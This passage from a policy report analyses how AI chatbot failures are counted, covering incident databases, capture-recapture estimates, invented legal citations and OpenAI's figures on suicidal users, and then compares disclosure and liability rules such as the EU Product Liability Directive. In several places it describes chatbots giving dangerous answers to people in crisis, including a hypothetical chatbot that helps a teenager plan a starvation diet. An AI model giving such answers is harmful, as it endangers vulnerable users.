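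The 4.7 percent figure for discrimination is also uncertain. It is 22 opinions out of 469, but the study covers 559 opinions, which would make the share 3.9 percent. Of those 559, 217 are about the use of AI in legal proceedings, and mistyping 217 as 127 would reduce the total to 469. Leaving out all 217 raises the share to 6.4 percent. Whichever total is right, discrimination is still at least twice as common among the incidents as among the opinions.

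The number of judicial opinions is not a reliable count of lawsuits, because a case that settles early may produce no opinion and a long one may produce several. The search also missed opinions that use a word such as "algorithm" instead of the search terms. The study doesn't cover state courts, so it excludes the Raine case and the other ChatGPT lawsuits grouped with it in San Francisco. For the incident database, the percentages imply a total of about 988 incidents, although the database had reached Incident 1192 the previous August. The newest incidents probably had no risk label yet.

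*Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) found a similar gap on a smaller scale in health care. It compared 19 harms from the AIAAIC Repository with 12 entries from two lists of lawsuits (10 distinct lawsuits). Four of the harms involved diagnostic tools, but none of the lawsuits did. Most of the lawsuits challenged insurers or state governments that had used software to refuse or cut care. Patients who are refused care know there is a decision to fight, but they may never learn that software contributed to a wrong diagnosis.

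### Why a single multiplier doesn't work

If researchers knew what share of failures people report, they could estimate the total from the number of reports. Drug safety researchers have measured this share for side effects, which doctors and patients report to regulators. In 2006 Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries, which gave 43 estimates. The median estimate was that 94 percent of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82 to 98 percent, according to *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*.

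If 6 percent of reactions are reported, the true number is about 17 times the number of reports. But the multiplier varies greatly. The table adds three examples from *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

| Reactions studied | Share reported | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in Canada | 4% | 25 |
| All 43 estimates (median) | 6% | 17 |
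| Particular serious reactions to particular drugs (median) | 15% | 7 |
| Severe allergic reactions in a group of 80 patients | 47.5% | 2 |
| Severe skin reactions at one Australian centre | 71.6% | 1.4 |

Severity doesn't predict the multiplier either, since one of the most dangerous reactions in the table has the lowest share reported. Researchers could calculate these shares only because they could compare the reports with a fuller count, such as one from hospital monitoring. Outsiders have no such count for chatbot failures, so they have no reason to think a multiplier of 17 is even roughly right there.

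The share reported also changes over time. In Ghana, reports of drug reactions rose from 13 to 126 per million people between 2012 and 2018, according to *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023). This was probably because more people were reporting, since medicines are unlikely to have become ten times as harmful in six years. Multiplying both figures by 17 would still show a tenfold rise in harm.

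Publicity could also distort estimates of AI incidents by changing how often people report them. Suppose a chatbot fails 1,000 times a year and people report 6 percent of the failures. Multiplying the 60 reports by 17 gives 1,020, which is close to the true number. The next year, a famous lawsuit makes people three times as likely to report. The chatbot still fails 1,000 times, but there are now 180 reports, and the same multiplier gives 3,060.

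*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes ways of insuring against AI failures, warns that attention to AI increases reports to the AI Incident Database, but that journalists may lose interest in individual failures as AI becomes routine. It suggests that the growing under-reporting is probably the larger effect. If so, failures could be rising even if the number of reported incidents stays flat.

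### Estimating the missing cases from two lists

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are missing from both. Biologists use it to estimate fish populations by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of the next catch is marked.

Suppose one database lists 300 incidents, another lists 200, and 60 appear in both. The second database has found 60 of the 300 incidents in the first, or 20 percent. If it finds 20 percent of all incidents, its 200 incidents imply a total of 1,000. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives the formula, where *N*<sub>A</sub> and *N*<sub>B</sub> are the lengths of the lists and *N*<sub>AB</sub> is the number of cases on both:

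*N* = (*N*<sub>A</sub> × *N*<sub>B</sub>) / *N*<sub>AB</sub> = (300 × 200) / 60 = 1,000

The two databases together contain 440 different incidents, so if the estimated total of 1,000 is right, 560 are missing from both. Chance alone gives that estimate a 95 percent interval of roughly 800 to 1,200.

A bigger problem is that the formula assumes the lists are independent, so that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably draw on many of the same news sources, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). An incident that no journalist covered is very unlikely to be on either list, so the 1,000 is at best an estimate of how many incidents made the news. If only a quarter of incidents made the news, the total would be 4,000. Famous incidents are also likely to be on both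 lists, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low even for incidents in the news.

Matching errors can raise the estimate instead. If an analyst recognises only 40 of the 60 shared incidents because the databases describe the others differently, the formula gives 1,500. The analyst would also have to merge the OECD's repeated entries for Adam Raine's death before using the formula. But unless such errors are large, the true total is probably higher than 1,000, because both databases miss incidents that the news doesn't report.

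The method works better when the second list comes from a different kind of source. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) compared the *Guardian*'s list of people killed by US police in 2015, compiled from news reports, with official death records. It found 487 deaths in both sources, 599 only on the *Guardian*'s list and 36 only in the official records. From these counts, it estimated that both sources had missed another 44 deaths, for a total of 1,166. The *Guardian* had found 93 percent of that estimated total, while the official records had identified 45 percent.

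Other news-based lists of police killings contain almost the same deaths as the *Guardian*'s. If Feldman and colleagues had compared two news-based lists, the large overlap would have suggested that hardly any deaths were missing. Their own two sources weren't fully independent either, because the police give information to both journalists and coroners. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which estimates deaths in armed conflicts, generally uses three or more lists for this reason, as it explains in its *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths*.

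Chatbot failures have no obvious second list to compare with the first, since a death certificate is unlikely to mention a chatbot. Even the conflicting counts of Autopilot deaths are not fully independent, because they share some sources.

### Invented legal citations

Lawyers and people who represent themselves sometimes file court papers that cite cases an AI model made up. A judge can look for a cited case, find that it doesn't exist and say so in a public decision, so outsiders can prove this kind of failure without the developer's records.

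Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting these decisions in April 2025. By 23 November 2026 he had found 2,334 cases through tips, targeted searches and software, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A decision in the database must discuss the use of AI more than in passing, and the court must have found or implied that someone relied on invented material. Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*.

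Each list's criteria for including cases matter when comparing counts. A British barrister's list reached 100 entries in October 2026, but it includes suspected and disputed cases (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

Most of Charlotin's entries rest on a judge's view of the material, so they are stronger evidence than a typical news-based incident report. They are less useful for comparing models because many don't name the AI tool. Vaquill AI, a legal data company, counted 587 US entries involving lawyers in October 2026, and only 117 of them named the tool.

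The database gives no error rate because nobody knows how many court papers contain citations written by AI, or how many invented citations went unnoticed. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares the roughly 955 US cases then in the database with the 40 million US cases filed since January 2023. It reports one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases, or about 0.002 percent. That rate is misleading because the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI, and the 955 include only those in which a court caught the invention and wrote about it.

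A laboratory test gives a very different number. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1, since replaced by newer models, had a hallucination rate of 6.57 percent. This is a real error rate, but only for those tasks and for citations no lawyer had checked.

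Trends in the database are also hard to interpret. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits the fall mainly to better AI models. That is plausible, but some of the fall could be because cases are added to the database late. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. Yet the database held only 690 in mid-December 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). If the quarters refer to decision dates, Charlotin must have found about 200 older cases afterwards, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

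eDiscovery Today doubted that better detection explained the earlier rise, because people would then have found more cases from 2023 and 2024. But if a judge in 2023 didn't check a citation, there is no decision about it for anyone to find later.

Researchers can get a better estimate by looking for failures themselves than by relying on reports. For *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers against databases of published work. Some real references also fail to match, because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the team measured how often this happened before ChatGPT and counted only the increase since then.

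By August 2025 the increase ranged from 0.21 percent of references on the biology site bioRxiv to 1.91 percent on SSRN, a site for social science and law. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the papers they studied contain about 147,000 hallucinated references from 2025 alone. They also checked the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv papers with unmatched references and found that 85 percent of the hallucinated references were still there, so a count based on what editors caught would have missed most of them.

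These percentages are useful to someone reading a paper, but they cover all references, most of which people probably found without AI. For someone about to ask a chatbot for sources, a more useful rate comes from experiments that asked models directly for references, in which between 19.9 and 91.4 percent were hallucinated.

Researchers could apply the same method to court papers by checking every citation in a random sample of filings, including those that no judge had questioned. This would be difficult because, as Liu and colleagues point out, many US court opinions are available only through paid services, if at all.

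### OpenAI's figures on suicidal users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, gives a small part of the denominator for ChatGPT. It estimates that 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025), so the estimate comes to about 1.2 million people a week.

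OpenAI also estimated that 0.05 percent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Its figure for users covers only explicit signs. Neither figure shows how many people are affected over a year, which would be more than 1.2 million because different people are in crisis in different weeks. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not seem to have published newer figures of this kind.

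OpenAI made the estimates itself, using its own definitions, and warned that they might change materially as its methods improved. False alarms can inflate such an estimate. Suppose 1,000 in every million users show real signs of suicidal planning, and a detector catches 900 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users. It would flag about 1,900 people, more than half of them wrongly, and the estimate would be nearly twice the true number.

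A detector can also miss people. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that a classifier meant to block harmful content sometimes underestimated how severe the content was. OpenAI may have used a different system for the October estimates, but it published no error rates for that system.

The 1.2 million people are users in a situation where the model could fail, whether or not it did. That makes them a good denominator for the question raised by the Raine case, which is how often ChatGPT gives a dangerous answer when someone tells it about suicidal plans. Calculating that rate would also require OpenAI to publish the number of dangerous answers.

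OpenAI estimates that its updates reduced the rate of answers on suicide and self-harm that "do not fully comply" with its standards by 65 percent, but it did not publish the rate itself. If 10 percent of answers fell short before, 3.5 percent do now. If 1 percent did, the figure is now 0.35 percent. Assuming one relevant answer for each of the 1.2 million people, that would be 42,000 bad answers a week in the first case and 4,200 in the second. Both are consistent with everything OpenAI disclosed. The standard also seems to cover failures of very different severity, so an answer that left out a crisis line might count the same as one that described a method.

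OpenAI tested the updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The model met OpenAI's standards in 91 percent of them, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. But OpenAI had chosen conversations likely to produce bad answers, and it cautions that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. It would therefore be wrong to apply the 9 percent failure rate to 1.2 million people to estimate how many received a bad answer.

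Experts could estimate how often a failure happens by grading the answers in a large sample of real logs, like the 20 million chats in the copyright case. They would not always agree, though. When OpenAI had clinicians rate its models' answers on mental health, emotional reliance and suicide, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time about whether an answer was acceptable.

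## Choosing disclosure rules for AI developers

Legislators can require every AI developer to keep records or report failures. A judge can only decide what happens to the evidence in one case, and a plaintiff who settles gets only what the company agrees to. The table shows who can adopt each of six rules.

| Rule | Who can adopt it | Gap it closes | Legal position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
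| Duty to keep logs and old models | Legislator; judge, within one case | Evidence that disappears before anyone sues | EU duty for high-risk systems only, now postponed |
| Disclosure duty backed by presumptions | Legislator | Claimants who can't see inside the company | New EU directive, from 9 December |
| Limits on secrecy | Legislator; judge | Dangers known only to the two sides | In force in Texas and Florida; Congress has passed nothing |
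| Document archive | Settling plaintiff | Files lost to outsiders when a case ends | By agreement only |
| Access for vetted researchers | Legislator; settling plaintiff | Unknown failure rates | EU right for very large platforms and search engines |
| Protection for early reports | Legislator | Failures that only the company has noticed | Exists for pilots, hospitals and cyberattacks |

### Keeping logs and old models

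In the US, a company's duty to keep evidence ordinarily begins only when it should expect a lawsuit, so a deleted chat can be gone before a family learns it existed. A fixed retention period would prevent this.

Storing an old model costs little. If a model has two trillion weights and each takes up two bytes, they fill 4,000 gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte per month, storing them costs $80 a month, or $9,600 over ten years. Running the model again would cost more, because the company would also need the old software and suitable chips. A stored copy could also be stolen, though the company can keep it offline to reduce that risk.

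Chats are much harder because of users' privacy. The EU once required phone and internet companies to keep records of who had contacted whom, but not what they said, for six months to two years. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down that law, partly because it covered practically everyone, including people with no link to any crime. A law that made developers keep everyone's chats would be more intrusive and would probably fail in the same court.

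A narrower duty has a better chance. The developer could keep chats for three years if its own systems flagged them as a serious danger or if they led it to close the account. This would miss the failures that those systems don't flag, so the developer should also keep a small random sample of all chats, with identities removed. If a chatbot handles a billion chats a week, keeping one in 10,000 gives about 5.2 million a year. A failure that happens twice in a million chats would appear about ten times in that sample, enough for a rough estimate of its rate.

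The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but most general chatbots are not classed as high-risk. Plaintiffs' lawyers would gain most from extending the requirement to those chatbots. OpenAI would probably oppose this, since it fought a 2025 court order to keep chats that users had deleted.

### The EU's new disclosure duty

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It counts software as a product, whether or not people pay for it, whereas the plaintiffs in San Francisco are still arguing that ChatGPT is one. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data, and the injured person doesn't have to be the user. It wouldn't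 cover damage to someone's reputation.

Under Article 9, a claimant who has sued and shown that their claim is plausible can get a court order requiring the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and consider trade secrets and the interests of third parties. The company can also ask for the claimant's evidence, which might include medical records.

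Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but adds presumptions, which are facts the court must accept unless the company disproves them.

| What happens in the case | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product is defective |
| The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | The product is defective |
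| The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage | The product is defective |
| The defect is established, and the damage is typical of it | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

Suppose a company launches a chatbot in Germany in February 2027. It helps a 15-year-old girl plan a starvation diet, and she ends up in hospital with heart damage. A claim could run like this:

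1. Her parents find some of the chats on her phone and sue. The chats and hospital records should make the claim plausible, so they ask for the full log, the hidden instructions, any safety flags and the company's tests on eating disorders. According to the directive's recitals, its introductory explanations, as published by the Council of the European Union, the company may even have to compile a new document, such as a table of test results by model version.
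2. If the company has the test results but withholds them, the court must presume that the chatbot is defective.
3. If the company discloses everything, the parents must show that the chatbot was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A warning on the screen doesn't excuse a defect, and the company must allow for how children foreseeably behave. The parents probably can't rely on an "obvious malfunction", because the recitals' example is a glass bottle that explodes.
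4. If the tests show that the chatbot often helped teenagers starve themselves, the parents have strong evidence of a defect. The court may then presume that it caused the heart damage. But the recitals base what is "typical" mainly on similar cases, and courts have decided few about chatbots.
5. If the cause is still too complex to prove, the parents need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. They don't have to explain how the model works inside. The company could respond with messages showing that the girl had stopped eating a month before her first chat.

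Article 9 is weak because it covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If the company had already deleted the log under its normal policy, it would have nothing to disclose and the first presumption might not apply. A logging law would help, because the recitals extend the presumption of defect to products that lack legally required logging equipment. Legislators who want these rules to work for chatbots should make logging a safety requirement for the product itself.

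The directive helps journalists and researchers much less. Courts can keep trade secrets confidential even after the case ends. Governments must publish final judgments from appeal courts, and the European Commission will collect these in a public database. Cases that settle early won't appear in it.

The new rules cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left products launched that day under neither the old law nor the new one until the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed this to "after 8 December". Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that older products can also come under the new rules after a substantial update. Unless product-safety law sets another test, an update is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type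 in a way the company's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. Someone harmed by a new model inside an old chatbot therefore has reason to ask for that assessment.

Each EU country has until 9 December to pass its own law implementing the Product Liability Directive, and many will be late. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania finished first, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, and the governing coalition presented it as an improvement in consumer protection in *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Slovakia has finished too, but in late November Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania had not, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). In September the Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) listed France and Ireland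 among the countries without a published draft. Until a late country passes its law, claimants there usually can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, though judges must interpret existing national law in line with it where they can.

Countries may not make their rules stricter or laxer than the directive, but they can decide how specific a request for evidence must be. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, the European Justice Forum, which represents businesses, warns that uneven national laws will increase the risk of lawsuits and wants official guidance on Article 10. The guidance would help claimants too, because neither side can yet predict what a court will count as "excessively difficult".

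### Limiting secret settlements

Texas's Rule 76a, which the state's Supreme Court adopted in 1990, presumes that court records are open. Anyone who wants to seal a record must show a specific, serious and substantial interest that clearly outweighs both the presumption of openness and any probable harm that sealing would do to public health or safety. The judge must give public notice and hold an open hearing. The rule can also cover unfiled settlement agreements and discovery documents if they concern a probable danger to the public. Most other American courts apply a much weaker test to such documents.

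Under Florida's law, also from 1990, any part of a settlement that conceals a "public hazard" is unenforceable. The law defines a hazard as something that has caused and is likely to cause injury. An AI company could argue that a model it has withdrawn is no longer likely to hurt anyone. A new law should explicitly cover withdrawn models, because the company may have built its next model in much the same way.

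Members of Congress have proposed a federal rule to stop judges from restricting access to information relevant to public health or safety. *Private Data, Public Safety* (Fan, 2015) lists House versions of this Sunshine in Litigation Act from 2008, 2009, 2010, 2011 and 2014, none of which became law.

Alaska's legislature considered a similar bill in the early 1990s, and its opponents set out most of the objections AI companies could raise today. The American Tort Reform Association (1992) wrote that 28 states had rejected such laws. It argued that courts exist to settle disputes, while agencies such as the FDA are responsible for informing the public about dangers. It also feared that companies would settle less often without confidentiality, and that witnesses and trade secrets would be exposed. A lawyer for insurers added that a judge would have to decide whether a product was dangerous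 before the trial, and that outsiders could make a $25,000 case too expensive to pursue. A lawyer for carmakers predicted that companies would fight every request for a sensitive document.

The objections about burden are sound. A judge who had to review millions of discovery documents for possible hazards would have little time for anything else. A rule limited to settlement terms and the documents the parties relied on would create much less work. Even without a new law, a judge can refuse to sign a protective order that requires the plaintiffs to destroy safety documents when the case ends.

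The association also called the safety information that comes through courts "minuscule". Its members included Merck and Pfizer, whose internal documents on rofecoxib and gabapentin later came out through lawsuits. Agencies can study a whole industry without waiting for a lawsuit, as the FTC is doing with companion chatbots, but they also withhold information. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA accepted some reports of problems with medical devices through a system closed to the public. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, count 5.8 million such reports, more than two million of them about injuries or deaths.

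Trade secrets also have some constitutional protection. In 1984 the US Supreme Court held that the government may owe a company compensation if it discloses secrets that it had promised to protect. The company had no such claim over data it submitted after the law explicitly allowed disclosure. Legislators should therefore specify in advance which AI records may become public and when a company may delay or redact them.

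### Archives and vetted researchers

A plaintiff can ask for a document archive without any new law, as the states did with tobacco and Juul. The company will want something in return, often a smaller payment. One bereaved family has little power to insist, but the lawyers leading the 33 ChatGPT cases in San Francisco have more leverage. They could ask for test plans, results and staff memos, leaving out users' chats and delaying the release of anything that would expose a filter still in use.

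Chats are better shared with vetted researchers than with the public. Fan proposes "bounded access", in which trained researchers see detailed private data under the supervision of an ethics board, while the public gets a simpler version. Companies would have less reason to fear for their trade secrets, and researchers could calculate failure rates. But Fan would also allow the data to hide which companies and products it came from, which would make it unsuitable here because an investigator needs to know which model failed.

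Because a chat can identify someone even if it doesn't name them, researchers could run their searches on a secure computer and take away only counts and approved excerpts. The regulator should run that computer, because the company could otherwise control what the researchers find. This would require public money and staff who understand the logs.

The EU's Digital Services Act already lets vetted researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines. The act doesn't cover AI models as such, so researchers can request a chatbot's data only if regulators treat the service, or part of it, as a very large platform or search engine. The United States seems to give researchers no comparable federal right.

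### Protecting companies that report early

A company that reports a failure gives plaintiffs a dated record of what it knew. Some legal protection for reports might therefore encourage companies to disclose failures like the false police tip, which nobody outside the company would have recognised. But if the law protected everything in a report, a company like Fujitsu could send its error log to a regulator to keep it from the people it had harmed.

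Hospital error reporting is a better model for AI disclosure rules. Under a 2005 US law, hospitals can send their analyses of errors to a patient safety organisation and generally keep those analyses out of lawsuits, but patients' original medical records are not protected. An AI law could similarly protect a company's written analysis of an incident while leaving logs, test results and bug reports open to discovery. It could also reduce fines for companies that report incidents within days and tell the victims, without reducing what those companies owe the people they injured.

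California exempts incident reports under SB 53 from public-records requests, but the company can still be sued. A 2015 federal law protects companies from liability for sharing technical signs of a cyberattack. A draft AI bill from June 2026 would extend that law through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The law's protection might cover sharing information about a hacking agent, but not about a model that gave dangerous advice to a teenager.

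### What lawsuits did to new medical devices

Companies also argue that more disclosure means more lawsuits, and that lawsuits discourage new products. Galasso and Luo tested the second claim on 45 leading medical device makers from 1995 to 2020. They divided each company's business into product categories, such as pulmonary valves, and compared the same company and category in years with and without large injury litigation. Sixteen of the companies faced such litigation, in 28 of the 2,089 categories.

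During litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, a sued company was about 40 percent less likely to apply to the FDA to sell a new device in the category under litigation. Across the whole sample, companies applied in 11 percent of the years they were active in a category, so a 40 percent fall from that level would leave about 7 percent. Rivals in the same category also applied less often, but the drop was smaller. Applications recovered soon after the litigation ended, and the companies didn't apply less often in other categories or file fewer patents. Devices introduced during and after the litigation were safer than earlier ones.

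A company might have slowed down anyway, for example because its device was already failing. Galasso and Luo therefore used two outside factors that affected how likely lawsuits were: whether the FDA's problem reports were public, and a 2008 Supreme Court ruling that federal law overrides many state-law claims over devices that have passed the FDA's strictest approval process. Both tests supported the main result.

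The harm to innovation is therefore real, but in this industry it was limited and came with safer products. It could be greater for AI developers, because a chatbot company may depend on one product, while a device maker can move its staff to another category during litigation over hip implants. The study also covers large companies that were sued, so it can't show how many small companies never started because they feared a lawsuit.

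Lawyers tell companies to be careful about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because plaintiffs may present the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. Companies that followed this advice might postpone safety updates, which would be particularly harmful for chatbots. The EU's directive reduces this problem by stating that a better later version doesn't by itself make the earlier one defective.

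### The fight over state laws

Federal law can preempt, or override, state law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state AI laws.

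The group is right that an executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges. But federal pressure may lead states to change their laws without a ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker version in May, before any court had decided the lawsuits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI brought against it.

Congress can override state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports.

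In July, Obernolte and Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to report incidents and undergo independent audits. Obernolte says it would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One national reporting form would certainly be simpler than fifty, but the bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan instead proposed a "floor" that would leave more protective state laws in place.

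The table shows what each version would probably do.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's floor, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| State incident-reporting laws | Blocked for three years, if they target development | New duties blocked; existing ones open to dispute | Survive if more protective |
| State suits under ordinary consumer law | Probably continue | Continue, because the bill preserves generally applicable law | Probably continue |
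| A new state duty to keep logs | Open to dispute | Open to dispute, since it isn't one of the three named areas | Survives if more protective |

Even if a federal law set only a minimum standard, people could still dispute whether a state's rule met it. If the federal law required reports within three days but only after a death, and the state allowed 15 days but covered more incidents, a court would have to decide which was more protective.

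None of this is law yet. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take control of the House in January.

The phrase "generally applicable law" may matter most to people harmed by a chatbot, because the suits by the Raines and the state attorneys general depend largely on such law. If judges read the phrase narrowly, developers could gain some of the protection that makers of the most strictly approved medical devices gained in 2008, after which the number of lawsuits over those devices fell. Those makers had already given the FDA clinical evidence that their devices were safe. The FRONTIER Act would require audits and reports, but no agency would have to approve a chatbot before the public used it.
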